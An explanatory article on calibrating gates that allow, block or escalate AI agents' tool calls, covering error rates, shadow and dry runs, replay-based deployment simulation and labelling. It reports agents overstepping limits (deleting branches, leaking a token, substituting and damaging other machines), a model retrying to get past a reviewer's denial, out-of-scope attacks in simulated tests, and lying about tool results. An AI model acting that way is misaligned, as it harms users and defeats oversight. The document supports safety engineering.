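# Setting thresholds for gates on AI agent actions from observed behaviour before deployment

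## What a gate on an AI agent's actions is and what its threshold decides

An AI agent is a software system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, chooses actions that other programs carry out. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools, and notes that it can run with little or no human oversight.

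The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line, a database client or a payment service. The model only produces text, so to delete a disk it writes a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The scaffolding runs the request and passes the result back to the model as text. Other software can inspect the tool call before the scaffolding runs it. A gate is a check at that point that allows the proposed action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

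*AgentTrust* (2026) describes such a check and gives a fairly complete list of the information a gate can use. Its record of an action holds the type (file deletion, shell command, network request and so on), the tool's name, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw command or query, the time, and optionally the session. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, block and review. An action with a warning still runs, so in practice an action goes ahead, stops, or waits for a person or a second policy.

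The harm a gate is meant to prevent can happen without an attacker or malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour: an agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

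While a person reads and approves every action, that person's judgement is the gate, and nobody has to set a threshold. Once the person leaves, the threshold must already be set. Some actions are irreversible, so if a company finds the right threshold by trial and error on live systems, each error is a real deletion or leak. Keeping a person on every prompt doesn't guarantee careful review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but a rate that high suggests that many people click without reading. Starting with a very strict gate and loosening it later also has a drawback, because people turn off checks that interrupt them too often.

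### Four kinds of threshold

The threshold is the level at which the gate stops allowing an action. It takes four quite different forms, only one of which looks like an adjustable number.

A threshold can be a cutoff on a risk score. A classifier or other model scores each action, with higher scores meaning harm is more likely, and the gate stops every action that scores at or above the cutoff. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a ready-made check of this type. A model compares each proposed tool call with what the user asked for and returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the two do not match. In the sample configuration, the check trips at 0.7. It should trip, for example, if a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money to an unknown recipient. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes,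 and a cutoff of 0.7 may be much stricter with one model than with another.

Many gates have no score. They rely on a checking model's yes-or-no answer, so the wording of the model's instructions determines how strict they are. For example, the fast first stage of the gate in Anthropic's coding agent is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer with a single word. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for the company's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer follows a written policy that customers can edit. Rewriting a sentence of such a policy moves the threshold, just as changing 0.7 to 0.6 does, but the only way to find out how far is to run the new wording on cases with known answers.

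A count threshold applies to a sequence of actions. Codex interrupts its agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Counts can also apply to the actions themselves. A sample rule in *Authoring temporal policies*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, denies the fourth money transfer within five minutes. The rule counts within one session only, and AWS warns that a caller who supplies the session identifier can reset the count by starting a new session. *RATION* (2026), a research design, sets softer thresholds on call counts and accumulated amounts. A call that would exceed one of these behavioural thresholds waits while the agent receives feedback, and the threshold then rises by a factor of 1.5. A limit of ten calls would become 15 and then 22.5, so it slows the agent more than it caps its calls. *RATION* also has hard prohibitions, which stay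 fixed.

Limits on value or scope don't need a model's judgement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a refund tool that lets one named user issue refunds of less than $500, and the gate denies everything else by default. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", so the rule wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. Scope can also mean a class of actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those that run freely, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval.

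Working gates mix these forms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an action if the estimated probability of success falls below a confidence threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit. The score measures success, so low values trigger the gate. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a single AgentCore policy can combine conditions on a call's inputs, counts, running totals and a score. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) adds that the policy is evaluated outside the agent's own code.

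*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score must never replace fixed prohibitions. If company policy forbids sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, a low score should not let the data through. The score should instead be used to identify which permitted actions need an extra approval or closer logging. This seems right, because a score is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong. Observed behaviour is indispensable for setting the score's threshold. A finance department can set a $500 limit directly, but nobody can derive a risk-score threshold of 0.5 from policy, because its effect depends entirely on the scores that harmful and harmless actions receive.

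### Error rates in an invented example

In an invented example, a company wants an agent to maintain its computing infrastructure by restarting servers, changing configurations and clearing old storage. Over four weeks the agent proposes 20,000 actions, about 700 a day, and engineers later judge 55 of them harmful. A classifier gives every action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the company considers a gate that flags (blocks or escalates) every action scoring 0.5 or more. This gate would flag 600 actions, including 36 of the 55 harmful ones.

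| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (0.5 or more) | 36 | 564 | 600 |
| Allowed (below 0.5) | 19 | 19,381 | 19,400 |
| All | 55 | 19,945 | 20,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any gating, 55 of 20,000, or 0.275%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, 564 of 19,945, or 2.8%. The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, 19 of 55, or 35%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate stops, 36 of 55, or 65%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 36 of 600, or 6%.

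The allowed-harm rate is the share of all actions that are both harmful and let through, which here is 19 of 20,000, or 0.095%. It equals the base rate times the miss rate, so it would double if the agent proposed twice as many harmful actions, even if the gate stayed the same.

These figures give very different impressions of the same gate. Of the actions it allows, 99.9% are harmless, compared with 99.7% if there were no gate. It stops about two thirds of the harmful actions but still allows 19 in a month. The rates count each harmful action equally, whether it restarted a test server or erased a customer database.

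The false-alarm and allowed-harm rates also depend on which actions the gate examines. Suppose that 10,000 of the harmless actions were file reads that all scored below 0.5, and that the company exempted reads from the gate. The gate would raise the same 600 alarms and miss the same 19 harmful actions, but the false-alarm rate would now be 564 of 9,945, or 5.7%, and the allowed-harm rate 0.19%. Both rates would have doubled even though the same actions would be allowed. This makes it risky to compare published rates for two gates without knowing which actions each one examined. Codex's reviewer, for instance, examines only actions that need approval to cross a sandbox boundary.

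### Moving the threshold

If the company lowers the cut from 0.5 to 0.4, the gate still flags the same 600 actions and also flags any that scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The miss rate and the allowed-harm rate fall or stay the same, and the false-alarm rate rises or stays the same. Raising the cut does the reverse. A cut of 0 flags all 20,000 actions, so the gate stops every harmful action and every harmless one, and 0.275% of its alarms are correct. A cut above the highest score flags nothing, so the allowed-harm rate equals the base rate.

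Between the extremes, the effect of moving the threshold depends on which actions score near it. If no actions scored between 0.4 and 0.5, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 changes nothing. If 300 did and three of them were harmful, the company would catch three more harmful actions and raise 297 more false alarms. Choosing a threshold means choosing how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra harmful action caught, and that number usually rises as the threshold is lowered. Moving the threshold never reduces both false alarms and missed harmful actions at once. To reduce both, the company needs a classifier that separates harmful from harmless actions better, perhaps because it has more information about each action.

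### Why most alarms are false

A gate that is wrong in 94% of its alarms looks broken, but the classifier in the example is decent: it flags 65% of harmful actions and under 3% of harmless ones. The trouble is that harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by more than 360 to 1. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

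In the example, the numerator is 0.0018 and the denominator is 0.0300, so 6% of the classifier's alarms are correct. If one action in ten were harmful, 72% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this effect in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised them on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He acknowledged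 that his input figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of them. He also expected that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

Catching more harm therefore does little to raise the share of alarms that are right. If the infrastructure gate caught all 19 missed actions without adding a false alarm, 55 of its 619 alarms would be right, or only 9%. For half of the alarms to be right at the present recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 2.8% to about 0.18%.

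Test results can hide all this when the test set contains far more harm than real work does. OpenAI evaluated its prompt-injection check on 1,486 harmful cases and only 97 harmless ones. It reports a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall for the default model, but a check that flagged every case would have a precision of 0.94 on that set. The reported precision implies about two false alarms among the 97 harmless cases, or 2%. At the infrastructure agent's base rate, a check with those error rates would be right in roughly 11% of its alarms. The true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower, because two cases in 97 are too few to estimate it reliably. OpenAI also reports zero recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% for three of the four models tested, including the default. A single false alarm among 97 harmless cases exceeds 1%, so presumably at least one harmless case scored as high as any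 harmful one, and no threshold could have caught harm without also stopping that case.

### The agent and the checker

These figures depend on two models. The agent's model proposes the actions, so it determines the base rate and the mix of actions that reach the gate. The checker, the model that scores actions or answers the yes/no question, determines how well the gate separates harmful from harmless actions at a given threshold. The two are often different models, and a developer can replace either without changing the other. The gate in Anthropic's coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when its engineers first described it. Anthropic's *permission modes* now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual default, though users can choose another model. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the software uses the session's own model or, in some sessions, an Opus model, so the checker can change without anyone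 deciding to change it. The infrastructure company's 35% and 2.8% therefore describe one agent paired with one checker, at a threshold of 0.5, over four particular weeks of work.

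## Recording what the agent would do: shadow running, dry runs and replay

The infrastructure company in the invented example can calculate its gate's error rates because it has a record of 20,000 proposed actions. Such a record can be made in several ways, which would not all produce the same actions. The most realistic way is to let the agent do the real work while a person approves each step, but this puts live servers at risk. Feeding old logs to a model and recording what it proposes is the safest way because nothing can break.

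### The gate in shadow

When a gate runs in shadow, the agent proposes actions on live work and an engineer approves or refuses each one. The gate scores the same actions, but its verdicts only go into a log. ezrules' *Shadow Deployment* documents this mechanism in a program that applies rules to events such as payments. The program evaluates every event twice, returning the live rule's verdict to the caller and writing the candidate rule's verdict to a separate log. In a sample comparison over 4,820 events, the candidate rule would have held 612, 57% more than the 391 the live rule held. The log does not show whether the extra holds were correct.

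The company should log the score as well as the verdict. With scores, it can work out later what any threshold between 0 and 1 would have done, while verdicts logged at 0.5 only show what happens at 0.5. If the threshold is the wording of an instruction, the company has to keep everything the checking model read and run new wordings over it. It should also check that it has as many verdicts as actions. In ezrules, for example, errors in the shadow evaluation are silenced so that they can't disturb live traffic, and an event that lacks a field the candidate rule needs leaves no shadow result. The actions missing from a gate's log may well be the unusual ones.

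A gate in shadow never refuses anything, so its log can't show how the agent would react to its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a test that starts just after Codex's automatic reviewer has denied a request. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a very similar command, while Astra never did. Each retry would be another action for a live gate to check. A shadow log does contain the agent's reactions to the engineer's refusals, but the engineer may refuse quite different actions than the gate would, so the log is a poor basis for setting a count threshold such as Codex's three denials in a row.

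The agent also shouldn't learn what the gate concluded. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends sending a monitor's findings through a one-way channel to the human evaluator, because an agent that receives them may realise it is being observed and change its behaviour. Keeping the findings from an agent that maintains servers takes care, since the log may be on a server the agent can read.

With this design, the company's engineers would spend nearly 12 hours a day in total approving actions, assuming 700 actions a day and one minute per approval. Approved actions really run, so the protection depends on how carefully the engineers check them.

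### The agent in shadow beside a worker

The agent itself can also run in shadow. An engineer handles each ticket as before, while the agent receives the same ticket and records what it would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this arrangement for software that controls networks. The new controller logs its choice at each step while the existing controller acts. Both receive the next reading from the real network, so a strange choice by the new controller doesn't affect its next input.

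The drawback of shadow running is that the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices. Suppose the agent would have restarted a database that the engineer left alone. The log contains the proposed restart, but not what the agent would have done if the database had failed to come back. Once the engineer has fixed the problem another way, the agent's plan for the rest of the ticket no longer applies. The company can compare the agent's proposed action with the engineer's at each step, but a difference doesn't show that the agent was wrong, because the engineer may have made the worse choice.

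The direct risk is small, because only the engineer's actions take effect. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends a similar method for testing new versions of an agent, in which the new version receives a copy of live traffic but users don't see its responses. AWS lists the cost as the infrastructure needed to run both versions in parallel. When the agent shadows a human worker, the company also pays a salary, and the record grows only as fast as that person works.

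### Dry runs and replay

In a dry run the agent handles a whole task alone, but the tools that would change anything are disabled or faked. The company can record thousands of complete sequences of intended actions overnight without an engineer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls this "shadow mode" when the inputs are real and the system blocks every external write, so the same name can refer to quite different designs. Safety depends on knowing which tools have side effects. Even a web search, which seems only to read, can send a password to an outside company in its query.

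A company can replay recorded actions through a new gate without running the agent or inventing test cases. The gate receives each action with its original context and returns a score. The company can repeat this for every candidate wording or threshold, paying only for the model calls. Anthropic and OpenAI both built test sets for their coding agents from logged actions. A company can also replay recorded contexts through a new agent, which then proposes its own next action in a situation that really occurred. Both kinds of replay are limited to what the company logged and to traffic from that period. ezrules therefore recommends replaying stored events first, to see whether a rule change is reasonable, and then running the rule in shadow on current traffic.

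*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also puts the safe methods first. Its sequence starts with offline tests and replay in a simulated copy of the network, followed by shadow running. The new controller receives a small share of real traffic only after these stages.

### How a dry run drifts from reality

The main flaw of a dry run is that the agent needs a reply to every tool call, but there is no true reply to an action that did not happen. Suppose the infrastructure agent receives a ticket about a nearly full disk.

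1. The agent lists the storage volumes. This changes nothing, so the tool really runs and the answer is true.
2. The agent proposes to delete an old backup volume. This is a genuine observation of its behaviour, because everything it has seen so far is real. The dry run doesn't delete the volume, but replies that it did.
3. The agent checks the free space. This is another real read, and the disk is as full as before. In live use the check would have shown the freed space, and the agent would have closed the ticket.
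4. The agent now faces a puzzle that exists only in the dry run. It may force the deletion, choose a second volume or conclude that the tools are fake. The log will contain an action that would not have occurred in live use.

The developer can fake the free-space reading too, but then has to decide how much space the deletion would have freed and keep every later reply consistent with that figure.

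In symbols, let $a_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$, $r_t$ the reply and $h_t$ everything the agent has seen before that step. The probability of a live run of $n$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(r_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ describes the agent and $E$ the environment. A dry run leaves $\pi$ alone and replaces $E$ with an invented version. The agent behaves as it always would, but in response to histories that might never arise. If each invented reply has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong in a way that matters, and the errors are independent, a run with $k$ invented replies is sound throughout with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 replies, that is 37%. With 200 replies it is 13%.

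The resulting bias can go in either direction. Many harmful actions follow a failure, so a dry run in which every call succeeds may make the agent look much safer than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, substituted three other machines without asking, and killed active processes on them. A dry run with a fake tool that replied "deleted" would have recorded three authorised deletions and no harm. A fake tool that returns too many errors could also lead the agent to try workarounds it would not try in live use.

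The first faked action in each run is therefore the most trustworthy, and each later one deserves less confidence. A simple precaution is to store with each recorded action the number of invented replies that came before it. If the harmful actions cluster late in the runs, the company should check whether the invented replies caused them before attributing them to the agent.

### Ways to supply the missing result

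The simplest fix is a canned reply, where the tool always returns the same success message. This works for tools whose replies carry little information, such as one that sends email. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading the log of a fake mail server to find out what the agent sent, instead of asking the agent. Canned replies fail when the agent's next step depends on the reply, as in the disk example.

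In a copied environment, the agent's actions take effect on the copy. If the agent deletes a volume from a copied server, the free space grows, so the server's later replies are consistent with the deletion without anyone scripting them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends wiping and refilling the environment before every trial, so that one run does not contaminate the next. Some things can't be copied, such as an outside payment service, colleagues who answer messages, or the load from real customers. A copy can also contain credentials that still work on the live system, so the agent could change the live system during a dry run.

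When nobody can copy a tool for testing, a language model can imitate it by reading each tool call and writing a plausible reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra this way, and OpenAI includes the results in the system card. Other language models simulated every tool in a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it had correctly recognised as fake, the runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in live use. AISI did not think it safe to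 assume this, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their scope.

The remaining option is to judge one step at a time. The developer takes a real history, asks the agent for its next action, records it and stops, so there is no need to invent a result for the action. The drawback is that the history comes from whoever did the original work, and the method misses harm that takes the agent several steps, such as copying a credential at step three and misusing it at step nine. For a threshold on single actions, this seems the best starting point, since the gate also evaluates one action against the history before it. Testing for harm that builds up over a sequence requires a copied environment.

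### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues that OpenAI released in June 2026. The researchers tried to forecast, before release, how often a new chat model would misbehave. They randomly sampled conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies. The forecast rate for each misbehaviour was the share of replies that showed it, and after release the researchers checked the forecasts by labelling real traffic the same way.

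The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 concerned disallowed or unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine covered behaviour such as lying about tool results or showing awareness of being in a test. The data came from ChatGPT users who allow such use, and excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and Codex traffic. Because this main part of the study covers what a model writes, it provides little direct evidence about what an agent does.

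The models seldom recognised replay as a test, which gave it an advantage over handwritten tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of the simulated traffic, and between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional test sets.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before deployment. They made the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively.

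The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, those in which a content category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it found no violations in any model and so predicted no change. Only four of the 13 changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation got all four right.

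Forecasting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 15 per 100,000 when the truth is 10 is an error of that size. The more demanding comparison is with the lazy assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. To make it, Williams and colleagues scored a forecast rate $p$ against $K$ observed cases among $N$ replies with

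$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

which is lower when the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the lazy assumption's (p = 0.66). The following table shows why, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate (GPT-5.4) |
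|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which assuming no change would have missed. On fabricated facts, it did worse than that assumption by almost exactly the same margin. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, where the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

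The simulation came closer than the lazy assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. So it helps most where the rate has changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those are.

### Where the errors came from

Differences between the simulated and real environments could have made the forecasts inaccurate, as could differences between the old conversations and those users went on to have with the new model. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Any gap between that run and GPT-5.4's real traffic had to come from the environment, because the conversations were the right ones. The gap between the run on GPT-5.4's conversations and the run on GPT-5.2's measured the effect of using older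 conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since corrected. For its next generation of models, OpenAI reports a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It could not check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly because the simulation had changed too much since then.

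The researchers also tried older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose only from 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for a company with few recent logs, but the result is for chat, and an agent with new tools may face situations that no old log contains. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers concluded that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better than their approach of sampling from a long period.

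Rare behaviour is also hard to measure this way. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything less frequent than 1 in 200,000 messages. The study drew about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, so a behaviour that rare would turn up about once. The limit for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour in real traffic was a higher rate, 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%). Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times among roughly 700,000 sampled items. At 1 in 35,000, the expected number is 20, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The infrastructure agent takes 700 actions a day, so a disaster that occurs once in 200,000 actions would happen about every nine and a half months, and a replay of this size could easily miss it.

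### Simulating an agent's tools

To test coding agents, the study had a language model imitate the agents' tools. A single run of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, code and outside services. The researchers could not rebuild all of that, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have leaked data or damaged something. They used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees in Codex, chosen from those for which the full state of the code was available.

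Williams and colleagues gave the imitating model four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get the identical reply, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually execute commands
- a database of past tool calls and their replies, to show what a reply from a given tool usually looks like
- read-only access to network services

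The original run is especially useful for reproducing failures, which the researchers say often induce misbehaviour and which a simulator might otherwise leave out. It helps less once the new agent takes a different path from the old one, which is when the simulator starts inventing results.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to choose the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good result, but the judge and the tool simulator were both built on GPT-5.4. A simulated reply can also look real and still be false, since an invented disk reading of 40% is as plausible as the true 60%. It is more reassuring that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misaligned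 behaviour were close to those in real use.

OpenAI has since used the method for two more releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misaligned actions than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees began to use the model. For Astra, OpenAI ran both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as severe, meaning that they included behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

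However, the simulated runs had become less realistic. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives the 42.6% more weight than the awareness rates because the original traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This addresses part of the concern about test awareness, but only for awareness that the models put into words.

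### What a rate forecast gives someone setting a threshold

A forecast of this kind estimates a base rate but not a miss rate, because no gate was involved. Two agents with the same forecast could need very different thresholds if one agent's harmful actions score 0.9 and the other's score 0.3.

The base rate also has to be converted to a rate per action if the gate judges single actions. OpenAI's figures count replies or final turns, and one turn by a coding agent can contain many tool calls. Astra's 34 flags are 0.063% of tasks. If each task had 20 tool calls and each flagged task had one harmful call, the rate per action would be about 0.003%. Using the rate per task instead would greatly overstate the share of the gate's alarms that are correct.

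If the miss rate stays the same, the allowed-harm rate changes in proportion to any error in the forecast base rate. If the infrastructure agent's base rate turned out to be 1.5 times the forecast, the gate would let through about 28 harmful actions in four weeks instead of 19. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would raise that to about 400. Comparing the simulated rates of two models is safer than relying on either rate alone, because many simulator faults affect both models alike. A company can use the ratio to help decide whether a new agent needs a stricter gate than the old one, but can't set the threshold from the ratio on its own.

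The recorded runs are more useful for this purpose than the published rates. A company that replays its own logs through the agent can pass every proposed tool call to the gate and store the scores, which it needs to calculate both error rates at any threshold. But at Astra's rate of severe flags, it would take nearly 88,000 tasks to collect 55 harmful examples, the number the infrastructure company had. Somebody would then have to find the harmful tool call in each flagged run and check the unflagged runs for harm that the monitor had missed.

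## Labelling the recorded actions as harmful or harmless

A shadow log records which actions the agent proposed, but not whether they were harmful. The infrastructure company has to label each action as harmful or harmless, without relying on the gate it is testing, before it can calculate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. It can use the approvals that users gave at the time, ask experts to review the actions later, have another model grade them, or add invented cases whose labels it knows because it wrote them.

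The text of a command often isn't enough to label it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same two-part command in two workspaces. In one, the command would delete a folder that the compiler will recreate. In the other, where the build script differs, it would delete the source code and its history. The labeller therefore has to know what the action would do in the workspace where it runs and whether the user asked for it.

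When Anthropic grades sessions with a model, it scores the severity of an action separately from how explicitly the user asked for it. Severity runs from 0 to 10: overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible company-wide harm scores 10. A company that stores both scores can later change its definition of "harmful" without relabelling every action.

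### What a user's approval is worth

Approvals are the easiest labels to collect, because a company that asks its users for permission already has them in its logs. But it is doubtful that approved actions can simply be labelled harmless and refused ones harmful. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, yet they reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they are willing to refuse when they engage with the question.

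A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how often people refuse a command known to be dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

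Anthropic sells the gate and used the study to support making it the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Even so, engineers guarding their own servers could catch three times as many harmful actions and still miss more than half.

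People also approve such actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%), even though they had seen very few prompts. Some probably liked what the agent proposed, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Someone can approve an action because they want it, without having judged it safe.

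Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, practitioners are probably less careful than the figures suggest. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also note that a refusal is ambiguous, because the user may be rejecting one action or the whole approach.

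People also refuse harmless actions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed a third of the threats and blocked a routine command that clears build output 45% of the time. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

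Suppose the infrastructure company used its engineers' live approvals as labels, and the engineers refused harmful actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers. They would refuse about 7 of the 55 harmful actions, and the other 48 would enter the test set labelled as harmless. If a perfect gate then flagged exactly the 55 harmful actions, about 48 of its alarms would be counted as false.

The measured recall would be even more misleading. If the engineers refused 3% of all actions, as Claude Code's users do, 600 actions would be labelled harmful, though about 593 of them were harmless. Assuming that the refusals were unrelated to the scores, the gate with its threshold at 0.5 would flag about 22 of the 600. Its recall would appear to be 4% instead of 65%, and a company that tuned the threshold to match these labels would be fitting the gate to its engineers' inattentive decisions.

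The false-alarm rate would rise only from 2.8% to 3.0%, because just 48 of the almost 20,000 actions have wrong labels. Approvals are therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often a gate will interrupt people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used them for this purpose. Its automatic reviewer accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and OpenAI tested safety on other cases. The reviewer may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%, since the researchers say that users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

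### Expert review afterwards

An engineer who reviews an action a week later can read the ticket, the history and the result, and isn't trying to clear an approval prompt. Later review is therefore the best of the four sources for ordinary actions, but it is also the slowest. At one minute per action, the 20,000 actions would take 333 hours, and unclear cases would take much longer. The reviewers shouldn't see the gate's score or the original approval, because either could influence their labels.

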